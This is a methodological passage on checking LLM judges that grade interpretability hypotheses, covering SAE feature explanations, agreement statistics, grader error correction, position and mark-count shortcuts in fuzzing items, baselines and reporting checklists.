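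For rating, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, offer a worked scoring guide. Their AI agent describes each SAE feature from both ends, covering the text that activates it and the words that become more likely when the agent strengthens it. It then proposes a connection between the two. One feature responds to tourism, and strengthening it promotes "Malibu", "Kauai" and "Puglia", so the proposed connection is from tourism to particular destinations. An LLM judge reads both descriptions, the evidence and the connection, and gives a mark:

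| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | No supported relation |
| 2 | The evidence contradicts the proposed relation |
| 3 | Plausible, but only weakly grounded in the evidence |
| 4 | Clear, with representative evidence from both ends |
| 5 | Strongly supported, specific and free of obvious contradictions |

A score of 4 or 5 is a pass. At the bottom of the scale, a connection that the evidence contradicts scores higher than one with no support, which is a little odd. This ordering affects averages and correlations but not which hypotheses pass.

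For the description of promoted words, Liu and colleagues give the judge a smaller job. It only marks which words fit the description, and a program works out the score:

score = (rise in promoted words that fit − fall in suppressed words that fit) / (total rise in promoted words)

Suppose strengthening a feature raises "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "furry" by 1, and lowers "fierce" by 2. The description "affectionate words" fits "cute" and "lovely", so it scores 5/6, or 0.83. "Words that describe animals" fits all three raised words but also fits "fierce", so it scores 6/6 − 2/6, or 0.67. The team's first version did not deduct for suppressed words, so the vaguer description would have won with a perfect score. The judge marks each word, which also makes its work easier for a person to check.

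*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses new examples to test a method for training SAEs. One language model writes an explanation of a feature from 15 texts that activate it. Another, GPT-5-mini, receives the explanation and 15 new texts, and lists the ones in which the feature should be active. The score is GPT-5-mini's accuracy. One explanation concerns words for round or circular shapes. Its new texts include mentions of a circular bezel, a drawing with two big round holes, and the eleventh round of a sports competition, so GPT-5-mini has to decide whether the feature should be active in the last of these.

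This task needs no reference explanation, because answers can be checked against the feature's actual activity. For Gemma, the equivalent would be listing which new prompts will produce the wrong range. The result is only meaningful if the test items contain no other cues to the answer.

### What agreement with people shows

Researchers usually check a grader by comparing it with people. The simplest statistic is accuracy, which treats the people's verdicts as the truth:

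accuracy = (verdicts that match the people's) / (all verdicts)

Correlation measures whether high marks from one rater go with high marks from the other:

*r* = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / √[Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² × Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²]

Here *x* and *y* are the two raters' marks for the same item. Spearman's version uses ranks instead of marks. A judge that marks every hypothesis one point higher than people do has a correlation of 1 with them but passes too many hypotheses.

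Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement between two raters, as Fleiss' kappa did for the Diplomacy judges. If one rater passes a share *a* of the items and the other a share *b*, chance agreement on pass-or-fail verdicts is *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Suppose people judge 95% of the hypotheses to be wrong. A grader that marks every hypothesis wrong is 95% accurate, but chance agreement is also 95%, so its kappa is 0.

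Two researchers rated 40 of Liu and colleagues' features without seeing the judge's scores or each other's. Their pass decisions matched the judge's on 38 and 37 of the 40 features, and matched each other's on 37 (κ = 0.83), so the judge agreed with each researcher about as often as they agreed with each other. The correlations with the judge were 0.81 and 0.78. With so few features, though, 38 matches out of 40 is compatible with a true agreement rate from about 83% to 99%. Both raters co-wrote the paper, so they may share standards for a good explanation that other experts don't.

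Such a check shows that the judge can stand in for those people on that question, which here was whether a connection is plausible. It can't show that the connection is real, because the people and the judge may both rate the same wrong hypothesis as plausible.

### How 97.3% agreement can go with a correlation of 0.74

Jin and colleagues had three people repeat the procedure for 30 features, writing their own explanations and making 450 predictions each. GPT-5-mini's predictions matched theirs 97.3% of the time on average, but the correlation between human-derived and model-derived scores averaged 0.74, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86.

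The two statistics have different units. The match rate is about single predictions, and the correlation is about the scores of the 30 features, each based on 15 predictions. A match rate of 97.3% leaves about 12 mismatches per person. Suppose these fall on 12 different features, so that each puts the two scores for that feature one prediction apart. If both sets of scores have the same average and the same standard deviation *s*, measured in predictions out of 15, then

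*r* = 1 − (average squared difference) / (2*s*²) = 1 − (12/30) / (2*s*²)

The correlation would be 0.98 with *s* = 3 and 0.74 with *s* = 0.88, so the published figures are consistent if the features' scores typically varied by less than one prediction. This is quite likely, because most methods in the main evaluation averaged about 0.92, or nearly 14 correct predictions out of 15. When almost every feature gets 13, 14 or 15 correct, a dozen mismatches are enough to change the features' ranking substantially.

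The 97.3% is the relevant figure for judging whether a feature should be active in a given text. The correlation matters more for ranking features, but even that may not be enough for ranking methods. SAEs trained with the new method scored 0.9239 and the standard version 0.9208, a difference of about a twentieth of a prediction per feature. In five further training runs of each, the standard version scored higher, 0.9311 to 0.9309. Jin and colleagues say in their abstract that the method enhances interpretability, but the scores support only the statement in their results that it makes no significant difference.

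### Good averages, poor single verdicts

Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, compared an LLM judge with human raters on interpretations of interviews with mathematics teachers. Five language models each wrote a one-sentence interpretation of each of 712 interview excerpts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded all 3,560 interpretations for faithfulness, correctness and coherence, and on two safety measures that proved irrelevant. People rated 60 of them, 12 from each model. Although the study doesn't cover model failures, its grader had a similar task, assessing short claims about what underlies a piece of text.

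The models' overall ranks were as follows:

| Model | Rank by people | Rank by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 5 |
| Command R+ | 5 | 4 |

Spearman's correlation follows from the differences in rank, *d*:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)] = 1 − 48/120 = 0.60

The agreement between the judge's and people's rankings of the five models is far from significant (*p* = 0.28). Han and colleagues suggest using such a judge to eliminate weak models, because it ranked the same two models lowest as people did. This is weak evidence, since two random rankings of five models would share the same bottom two one time in ten. The judge's averages also appear to cover all 712 responses from each model, while people's averages cover only 12, on different excerpts for each model.

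The results for individual responses were worse. The judge's coherence measure had the highest positive correlation with people's overall ratings of the models (0.67), but 59 of the 60 responses that people rated got the maximum coherence score. Four of the five models averaged between 4.99 and 5, so the correlation came from tiny differences between averages, and the measure could barely distinguish good responses from bad ones.

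The other measures varied more, and some of their scores were far from people's ratings. When a speaker exclaimed "oh my god, that's a lot", one model wrote that the interviewer was astonished. People gave this 4.89 out of 5 on average, while the judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because it added information that wasn't explicitly stated. In another case, a model turned a mumbled remark containing the words "for math teacher" into a description of extensive experience as an educator. The judge gave that a 5 and people gave it 2.22. Han and colleagues chose these cases for their large disagreements, so they aren't typical. But a hypothesis about a cause always goes beyond what is explicitly stated, so a judge that penalizes unstated information would tend to prefer hypotheses that restate the symptom.

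A grader's errors on single hypotheses may cancel out in an average over hundreds, but not when an engineer uses the grader to choose which hypothesis to pursue. They also matter for time to discovery, because one false pass ends the timing before the person has found the failure.

### Self-preference, order and length

Liu and colleagues cite evidence that LLM judges recognise and favour text they wrote themselves. This bias could have affected their own results, because the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote the hypotheses, graded them, and revised them in response to the grades. As a precaution, they had GPT-5.6 Sol grade the final hypotheses again from the same evidence. The two judges agreed on 87.1% of pass decisions about promoted words and 80.4% of those about the proposed connections.

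An agreement rate can't measure self-preference because it doesn't show the direction of the disagreements. A clearer test is to have two models write hypotheses and have both models grade all of them. Suppose model A passes 70% of its own hypotheses and 55% of model B's, while B passes 62% of A's and 57% of its own. A's hypotheses lead by 15 percentage points when A grades and by 5 when B grades, so the two models' preferences for their own work add up to 10 points.

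Order matters when a judge compares two texts. Han and colleagues cite work on judges of computer code that found verdicts changing with the order of the options, and also at random. Presenting the options in random order, as Kempf and colleagues did when comparing models, keeps the order effect from favouring one side, but the verdicts remain noisy. Repeating each comparison with the order reversed shows how often the order decided the verdict. This would also be an easy check on the matching rule of Meng and colleagues, whose judge is always given the reference first. The rule treats broader and narrower descriptions alike, so swapping the two texts should never change the verdict.

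A longer hypothesis can score higher for two reasons. First, a judge may mistake detail for quality. Experimenters can test for this by rewording hypotheses to twice their length without adding content and checking whether the scores rise. Second, in a matching task, a hypothesis that lists more causes has more chances to include the right one. Length limits reduce this advantage. Meng and colleagues cut descriptions off at 15 tokens, and Jin and colleagues ask for at most 30 words.

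All these biases matter more if they affect the study arms differently. Participants given activation descriptions may write longer hypotheses, or borrow phrases that a language model wrote, and score higher without being more accurate.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

If experimenters know how often a grader errs, they can correct for it. Sensitivity is the share of correct hypotheses that the grader passes, and specificity is the share of wrong ones that it fails. The passes consist of correct hypotheses that it recognised and wrong ones that it let through:

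observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and therefore

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In an invented experiment, the grader passes 50% of the hypotheses from people with a tool and 40% of those from people without it. Its sensitivity is 0.9 in both groups.

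| | With the tool | Without it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| Corrected, specificity 0.8 in both arms | 42.9% | 28.6% | 14.3 points |
| Corrected, specificity 0.7 with the tool and 0.8 without | 33.3% | 28.6% | 4.8 points |

When the error rates are the same in both arms, the grader's mistakes shrink the measured gap between them, here by a factor of 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7, so the raw scores understate the tool's benefit. If the grader accepts a larger share of wrong hypotheses from the tool arm, perhaps because they mention features and layers and sound expert, part of the apparent benefit comes from the grader's errors. If specificity in that arm were 0.66, the corrected gap would be zero.

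In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) asked a language model whether the five tokens most closely tied to an SAE feature share one coherent meaning. They compared its answers with those of a rule-based classifier, using equal numbers of features that the classifier clearly accepted and clearly rejected. Across six combinations of model and method, the language model's sensitivity ranged from 0.80 to 0.95 and its specificity from 0.86 to 0.995.

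In two of these combinations, the judge's overall agreement with the classifier was almost identical, at 90.8% and 89.8%. But its sensitivity was 0.954 in the first and 0.801 in the second, and its specificity was 0.862 and 0.995. The judge therefore accepted 54.6% of the features in the first and 40.3% in the second, a gap of 14 points in its raw answers, although the classifier had accepted exactly half in both. The classifier can also be wrong. Borderline features were left out, so the judge might well do worse on an ordinary mixture.

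Researchers have to check a grader separately in each condition and report its sensitivity and specificity, because these can differ between conditions even when overall agreement is the same. Liu and colleagues collected human ratings only for their own agent's output, so the ratings can't show whether the judge is equally accurate on the output of Claude Code, the agent they compared it with.

The formula applies only to yes-or-no verdicts, so experimenters must first convert marks into passes or fails. It becomes unreliable as the sum of sensitivity and specificity approaches 1, where the grader does no better than chance. It can also give impossible results, such as −7% for an observed rate of 15% with the error rates above. This usually means that the specificity used is wrong for that set of hypotheses.

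### How many human labels a check needs

The error rates are themselves estimates. With *n* wrong hypotheses, the standard error of specificity is

√[specificity × (1 − specificity) / *n*]

which is 5.7 points for a specificity of 0.8 and 50 hypotheses. Suppose experts label 50 correct and 50 wrong hypotheses from each arm, 200 in all, and find the rates in the second row of the table. The uncertainty in those rates alone gives the corrected gap of 14.3 points a standard error of about 8. The gap would not be distinguishable from zero however many people took part in the experiment. Halving the standard error takes four times as many labels.

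The check was meant to test whether the grader treats both arms alike. Pooling the arms would assume that it does, although it would reduce the standard error contributed by the same 200 labels to about 1 point. Fifty wrong hypotheses per arm are far too few to distinguish a specificity of 0.8 from one of 0.7. An 80% chance of detecting that difference requires about 290 per arm.

There is a more economical design. Nobody knows which hypotheses are correct before labelling them, but everyone knows which ones the grader passed. Experts can label a random sample of the passes and a random sample of the fails in each arm, and then

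true rate = observed rate × (share of passes that are correct) + (1 − observed rate) × (share of fails that are correct)

In the example, about 77% of the passes and 9% of the fails in the tool arm would be correct, which again gives 42.9% correct overall. If experts label 50 passes and 50 fails per arm, the standard error of the gap falls from 8 points to just under 5 for the same 200 labels. The experts shouldn't know the grader's verdict or which arm a hypothesis came from.

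Automated grading saves work when a study produces thousands of hypotheses. If a study produces only 200, experts can label them all with the same effort that automated grading would take, so it doesn't need a grader.

### When experts disagree

The two researchers who agreed on 92.5% of pass decisions for Liu and colleagues agreed less often when they compared what each feature responds to with what it promotes. They classified the two as the same concept, different but connected concepts, or having no established connection, and they agreed on 70% of the features (κ = 0.58). The examples suggest that the first two categories are hard to separate. A feature that responds to construction materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone" counts as the same concept, while one that responds to trucks and promotes "load" and "freight" counts as two connected concepts. A careful person could decide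 either case differently. The paper found that the two sides were different concepts or unconnected in 70.7% of the features it analysed, but that figure depends largely on where the line is drawn between one concept and two connected ones.

Adding raters won't make a vague question clearer. If the distinction between the categories doesn't matter, they can be merged. Otherwise, the experts need a sharper definition with examples of each category, and should then relabel everything.

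If the question is clear and the ratings are merely noisy, averaging helps. Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between items. If one rater has reliability *r*, the average of *k* raters has

reliability = *kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

In Han and colleagues' study, single raters had reliabilities of 0.49 to 0.55, and averages of three raters had reliabilities of 0.74 to 0.78. By the Spearman-Brown formula, if a single rater's reliability is 0.5, it would take an average of nine raters to reach 0.9. The formula assumes that raters make independent mistakes, and averaging doesn't correct a misconception they all share.

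A third expert can settle disputed yes-or-no labels. The original labels are still worth keeping, because experimenters can use them to calculate the corrected gap separately for each of the first two experts. If the tool helps by one expert's standard but not the other's, the result depends on what counts as correct, and experimenters should report that.

Sometimes a test can replace the experts' opinions. If two of them disagree about whether Gemma's error depends on the name `max`, someone can rename the parameter, run the prompt 30 times and count the wrong answers.

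## How a score can be earned without a good hypothesis

Even a grader that agrees with experts on most hypotheses can produce scores that are poor evidence of a hypothesis's quality if the test items give the answers away. Suppose a grader reads the hypothesis about parameter names and must pick which of 20 new prompts will make Gemma get the range wrong. If the experimenters listed the ten failing prompts first, a grader that noticed the pattern could get a perfect score without using the hypothesis, and the experimenters would wrongly credit the hypothesis.

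A score is evidence about a hypothesis only if it passes two checks. It must exceed the hypothesis-free baseline, the best score anyone could get on the same items using only how they were put together. It must also fall to that baseline or below when the experimenters shuffle the hypotheses, so that the grader judges each set of items by a hypothesis written for a different set.

### The centre-token shortcut

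Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, applied these checks to the automated grading of explanations for SAE features. In fuzzing, a common grading task, the grader reads an explanation and a short text with some tokens marked, then judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. In a positive item, the feature is active and the marks are on the tokens where it is strong. In a negative item, the feature is inactive and the marks are on arbitrary tokens.

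Neuronpedia stores the results of such tests. Chen sampled 500 random features of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and took their 1,001 test runs from the site, nearly all of them by Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B. Each feature had about 20 positive items and 5 negative ones, so a grader that accepted every item would be right about 80% of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of positive items accepted (sensitivity) and the share of negative items rejected (specificity), so this grader would score 0.5.

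The shortcut comes from how Neuronpedia's software builds the items. It cuts a 17-token window around the point where the feature is most active, which puts that point on the ninth token in 91.3% of positive items. It then marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest, so the ninth token nearly always gets a mark. For negative items, it picks which tokens to mark with a random-number generator that it restarts from the same seed each time, so the marks fall in the same places in all of a feature's negative items, and almost never on the ninth token.

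A program that outputs yes exactly when the ninth token has a mark reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the LLM graders averaged 0.838. The program scored higher than Gemini in 312 runs and lower in 59. It scored higher than Llama in 437 runs and lower in 23.

The number of marks is almost as revealing. The software marks only the strongly active tokens in positive items, but it counts every active token in those items when deciding how many marks to give a negative item. As a result, negative items average 3.6 marks and positive items 1.9. A program that only counts marks scores 0.969.

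### The most that marks can reveal

There is a limit to what any such program can score. Let *P*₊(*s*) be the share of positive items with some property *s*, such as having two marks, and *P*₋(*s*) the share of negative items with it. The total variation distance measures how different the two distributions are:

TV = ½ × Σ | *P*₊(*s*) − *P*₋(*s*) |

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. For any rule that depends only on the marks,

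balanced accuracy ≤ (1 + TV) / 2

The reason is that balanced accuracy equals ½ × (1 + yes rate on positive items − yes rate on negative items), and the gap between the two yes rates can't be larger than TV. Here is an invented example:

| Number of marks | Positive items | Negative items | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 50 points |
| 2 | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| 4 | 20% | 90% | 70 points |

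The differences add up to 1.4, so TV is 0.7 and the limit is 0.85. Saying yes to items with one or two marks reaches that limit by accepting 80% of the positive items and rejecting 90% of the negative ones.

Copying each negative item's marks from a random positive item of the same length would reduce TV to 0, and by the formula no rule based on marks could then beat 0.5 on average. Chen derived this design but did not build it.

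Removing one clue can leave another in place. Newer Neuronpedia runs for Gemma 2 2B use 127-token windows in which the peak can be anywhere, and the centre-token program scores only 0.552 on them. But negative items have 19.9 marks on average and positive items have 9.2, so counting marks scores 0.981, against 0.794 for the LLM graders. This result comes from only 27 runs on 12 features. The current version of delphi, an open-source package for this kind of grading, no longer centres its windows by default. But it always marks the same slot in negative items, and only 4.3% of positive items have a mark there, so rejecting every item with that mark scores 0.978. Chen also found that delphi had shown 10 of each feature's 50 test texts to the model that wrote the explanation.

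### Predicting activations

The study's other main task is simulation, described earlier. The grader predicts the feature's activity on every token, and the label's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity across all the texts together. On Neuronpedia's centred windows, predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for the rest gives an average correlation of 0.732, again without using an explanation.

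A different clue appears in a set of tests that OpenAI released in 2023, in which GPT-4 predicted the activity of neurons in GPT-2 XL. Each test mixes texts that activate the neuron strongly with random ones, and the files list the five strongest first. Chen predicted 1 for every token in the first five texts and 0 for every other token. Over 400 neurons, this rule scored a correlation of 0.227, while GPT-4's predictions scored 0.160. GPT-4 never saw the order of the texts, so it can't have used this clue, and Chen thought of the rule only after looking at the data. Still, a predictor can reach a correlation of 0.16 without any skill at picking out the right words. The Diplomacy judges had a similar advantage when researchers selected extracts that showed the behaviour.

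Chen separates the two skills by splitting the correlation:

*r* = *r*<sub>within</sub> √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + *r*<sub>between</sub> η η̂

Here *r*<sub>within</sub> measures how well the predictions pick out the active tokens within a text, and *r*<sub>between</sub> measures how well they separate active texts from inactive ones. η² is the share of the variation in actual activations that lies between texts, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. Someone who knew each text's true average activation but nothing about its words would score exactly η, which was 0.288 on OpenAI's tests. A good simulation report gives the two terms separately, because only the within-text term shows that the grader can find the right words.

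### Results on natural text

To remove the position clue, Chen cut 64-token windows from ordinary web text, with the peak at a random place in each. Each of the 49 features had about five windows in which it was active and five random ones. Two graders then predicted the activations: Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text, and Llama 3.1 8B, an open model.

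| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Jev with the real explanation | 0.331 |
| Jev with a shuffled explanation | 0.013 |
| Llama with the real explanation | 0.194 |
| Llama with a shuffled explanation | 0.019 |
| Best single position for all features | 0.015 |
| Best position for each feature separately | 0.171 |
| True average activation of each text | 0.166 |

The last two rows use the actual activations, so they are stricter than a real baseline. Jev beat both on most features. About 0.285 of Jev's score came from picking out tokens within texts and 0.045 from telling texts apart. Llama clearly used the explanations too, but it beat the best position for each feature on only 25 of the 49 features, which is no better than chance.

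On Neuronpedia's centred windows, the same graders fail the baseline check badly. Jev scores 0.478 and Llama 0.386, while always predicting the middle token scores about 0.72. The level of the score therefore can't be used to judge how good an explanation is. But the graders could still interpret the explanations, so failing this check doesn't show that a grader doesn't use them. Shuffling is a more direct test of whether the explanation made a difference, and an experiment needs both checks.

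### Did the graders use the shortcut?

The study shows that the shortcut exists, but it provides much less evidence that LLM graders use it. For the first 50 features, the centre-token program was wrong on only 16 items per grader. Eleven were positive items with no mark on the centre token, and the three graders accepted 9, 9 and 10 of them. The other five were negative items with a mark on the centre token, and every grader rejected all five. Graders who were reading the explanations would behave this way, but 16 items are too few to rule out that they sometimes followed the marks. The graders were also somewhat more accurate on features where counting marks worked well (correlations of about 0.3). They may have been using the count, or those features may have been easier.

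Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens it marked, so Chen reconstructed some of the marks from the software's code and had to infer which version had run. A wrong guess would affect only the positions of the marks in negative items. If those positions were completely random, with an average of 3.6 marks among 17 tokens, a mark would fall on the centre token about a fifth of the time. The centre-token program would then score 0.880, still above the graders' 0.838, but it would outscore them in only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could be chance. The result for counting marks doesn't depend on the positions.

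The shortcut also did not visibly change which features scored best. Jev ranked the 49 features similarly on centred and natural windows (rank correlation 0.73). Its ranking on centred windows was less similar to the ranking by how well the middle-token prediction worked (0.51). Using a test specified in advance, Chen therefore judged harm to the ranking "not shown". On artificial rankings, however, the test did not detect the position clue until the clue's weight reached 60%, so it could have missed a smaller reordering. The evidence also comes from only one grader and one SAE.

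A grader trained on such items would be more worrying. Chen trained a small model on explanations and centred windows to predict which tokens activate a feature, and it scored 0.526 on new features. The same model trained without explanations scored 0.438. Position may not account for all of that 0.438, because the model could still read the texts. On natural windows, the version trained with explanations fell to 0.193.

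### Baselines for the tool

An explanation can pass both checks and still be about something trivial. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. These models had no learned behaviour to explain. But in many settings, especially with the larger models, explanations of their features got fuzzing scores similar to those for the trained models.

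The likely reason is that even a random network preserves information about which word it received. An SAE can then find a feature that is active on "papers" or "trainers", which is easy to explain correctly. In the trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider variety of tokens, and some of these still had explanations that scored well. The average score didn't reveal this difference. Heap and colleagues claim only that these scores can't show whether SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones.

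They also ran a control in which the network received a new random vector each time a word appeared, so that words had no consistent identity. Fuzzing scores fell to about chance on this control. This is somewhat reassuring about the shortcut in the marks. The grading was based on delphi, and if their version placed the marks the way delphi does, a grader that merely followed the marks should have done well on the control too.

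For debugging, the equivalent control is the original model without the planted failure. If a tool's hypotheses about that model score as well as those about the altered one, the scores aren't evidence that the tool has found the failure.

Tools that turn activations into words need a baseline without activations. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) examined tests in which such a tool receives a model's activations for a text and answers a question, such as which currency a country uses. They also gave the text and question to the same model as an ordinary prompt. With Llama 3.1 8B, this baseline answered 64% of the questions correctly on average, while the tools LIT and Patchscopes got 64% and 38%. With Ministral, the baseline got 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%. These tests therefore can't show whether a tool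 has found anything in the activations that wasn't in the text.

### Vague hypotheses

A vague hypothesis can score well because it covers the right cases, even if it also covers many wrong ones. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that is active only for pictures of pets. If a grader checks only the pictures that activate the neuron, "animals" scores as well as "pets", because every pet is an animal.

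The same thing happens with model failures. In this invented example, a model fails on 10 of 1,000 prompts, and each hypothesis predicts which prompts will fail. With precision and recall defined as before, F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of correctly predicted failures divided by the number of prompts that failed, were predicted to fail, or both.

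| Predicted failures | Recall | Precision | Balanced accuracy | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the 10 failing prompts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Those 10 and 10 others | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Those 10 and 90 others | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 5 of the 10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

When the hypothesis in the third row predicts a failure, it is wrong nine times out of ten. Its balanced accuracy is still 0.95, because its 90 false alarms are a small share of the 990 prompts on which the model does well. F1 and IoU penalise those false alarms heavily. Precision alone ignores missed failures, so a hypothesis that misses half of them can still get a perfect score.

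Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether 18 measures give lower scores to descriptions that are too broad. They took correct labels for what activates a neuron, doubled their number by adding random wrong ones, and checked whether the score fell noticeably. Recall never fell. Balanced accuracy fell for 54% of neurons, and F1, IoU and ordinary correlation fell for more than 99%. But correlation fell for only 60% when half of the test inputs were chosen because they activate the neuron most, since such a sample contains few cases that would show a description is too broad. OpenAI's simulation tests similarly mix texts that strongly activate the neuron with random ones. Oikarinen and colleagues call passing this check a minimum requirement, and it doesn't make a measure reliable for every purpose.

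Experimenters can also make the items harder. A test of the hypothesis about Gemma should include prompts with misleading names that Gemma handles correctly. Someone relying on the hypothesis "Gemma is confused by code" would wrongly predict failures on these prompts.

In matching tasks, a broad hypothesis can match too many answers. "The model is biased towards certain users" would fit several planted failures. One simple penalty is to compare each hypothesis with the answers for all the planted failures in the experiment and divide the credit by the number it matches. A hypothesis that matches its own answer and four others would then earn a fifth of a point. This works only if the failures are different, since a good hypothesis about one of two similar failures could match both and lose credit.

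### Lists of guesses

An investigator can also cover many possibilities by submitting a list. If each guess has probability *p* of matching the answer and the guesses are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* guesses matches is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If each guess independently has a probability *p* = 0.1 of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 10% with one guess, 27% with three, 41% with five and 65% with ten. Real guesses aren't independent. Ten rewordings of one idea would still succeed only 10% of the time, while ten different ideas would always succeed if exactly one of them had to be right.

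Longer lists also change the measured uplift, even if everyone submits the same number of guesses:

| Chance per guess, without and with the tool | Uplift with one guess | Uplift with ten guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 15% | 5 points | 15 points |
| 30% and 40% | 10 points | 2 points |

In the first case, the list makes a small benefit look large. In the second, nearly everyone succeeds with ten guesses, so the benefit almost disappears. Each extra guess also gives the grader another chance to make a mistake. A grader that wrongly passes 5% of false hypotheses has about a 40% chance of passing at least one in a list of ten false ones.

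AuditBench's agents could submit ten predictions. Someone who knew its 14 behaviours could name ten of them without asking the model anything and succeed 71% of the time, more often than agents did with the best tool. The agents didn't have that list, so a fairer baseline would be ten guesses the same agent wrote before it talked to the model.

An answer can contain several guesses without looking like a list. In the tests that Li and colleagues examined, Patchscopes produced an output for each layer of the model that did the describing, and was counted as correct if any output contained the answer. It still did worse than the baseline, which had one attempt. Graders should also count a single hypothesis such as "the error comes from the parameter names, the length of the script or the comments" as three guesses.

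The simplest safeguard is to give both arms the same fixed number of guesses and limit the length of each guess. This makes the comparison fair but doesn't remove the distortions in the table. Scoring only the first answer removes them and suits cases where checking a hypothesis takes a lot of work. It is too strict when an engineer could easily test several ideas, because an investigator who put the correct explanation second would get no credit. Reporting results under both rules, as Karvonen and colleagues did for the two Claude models' guesses, avoids having to choose between them.

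Another option is to subtract a penalty *c* for each wrong guess and give one point for a right one. A guess then raises the expected score only if

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

The penalty can reflect the real consequences of a wrong hypothesis. If a correct hypothesis saves an hour and a wrong one wastes 15 minutes, *c* is 0.25, and investigators should submit only guesses they think have more than a 20% chance of being right. They need to know the penalty before they start, or the score will partly measure how cautious they are.

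### What a grading report should contain

Even a test without shortcuts can give different results when repeated. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) graded explanations of SAE features in two language models while changing the source of the texts, the random sample of texts, the model that wrote the explanations, or the wording of the explanations. Together these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE, which researchers usually want to compare.

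They measured stability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), a form of the reliability defined earlier. The ICC is near 0 if a feature's score depends mostly on the particular test. When only the random sample of texts changed, the ICC was about 0 for simulation and between 0.16 and 0.35 for fuzzing. Changing the wording of the explanations barely affected simulation scores (the ICC was 0.86 and 0.93 in the two models), but the ICC for fuzzing was only about 0.25. Average scores usually stayed similar, so the instability was easy to miss. With most measures, the ten highest-scoring features in one sample overlapped with the ten highest-scoring in another about as much as two random lists would.

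Chen's rankings were much more stable, with rank correlations of about 0.9 between halves of the same set of windows. The two studies used different graders, models and texts, so it isn't clear why their results differ. Until it is, anyone who uses these scores to choose individual features or hypotheses should repeat the test on a fresh sample first.

van der Ben and colleagues propose a minimum checklist of the source of the texts, how many there were and how the researchers selected them, the number of random samples, the model that wrote the explanations, and at least one measure of stability. They suggest treating scores as unreliable if the ICC is below 0.5. Their checklist doesn't ask about the grader, which they kept fixed, or about baselines. A report on hypotheses about model failures needs both:

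| Part of the report | Contents |
|---|---|
| Grader | Model and version, exact instructions, everything it sees, and its error rates in each arm |
| Items | Where they came from, how the experimenters selected, cut, marked and ordered them, and whether the author of the hypothesis had seen any |
| Baselines | Scores on the same items for the best hypothesis-free rule and for shuffled hypotheses |
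| Breadth | Precision and recall, with the share of items that are positive |
| Guesses | Number allowed and number submitted in each arm, with results for the first answer and the whole list |
| Stability | The result on at least one fresh sample of items |
| Raw data | Every item exactly as the grader saw it, with each hypothesis and verdict |

In an invented example, a grader given the hypothesis about Gemma's parameter names has a balanced accuracy of 0.84 on 200 new prompts, half of them failures. The same grader scores 0.52 with hypotheses written for other failures, and the best rule based on prompt length scores 0.61. A reader needs all three numbers to see that the hypothesis helped the grader and that prompt length alone would not explain the result.

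Experimenters should choose their hypothesis-free rules before seeing the results, because someone who tries hundreds of rules afterwards will find one that does well by luck. But they can't anticipate every shortcut, so the raw data are needed to check later for any they missed. Chen had to rebuild the marks on thousands of items because Neuronpedia had kept the graders' verdicts but not the marks.
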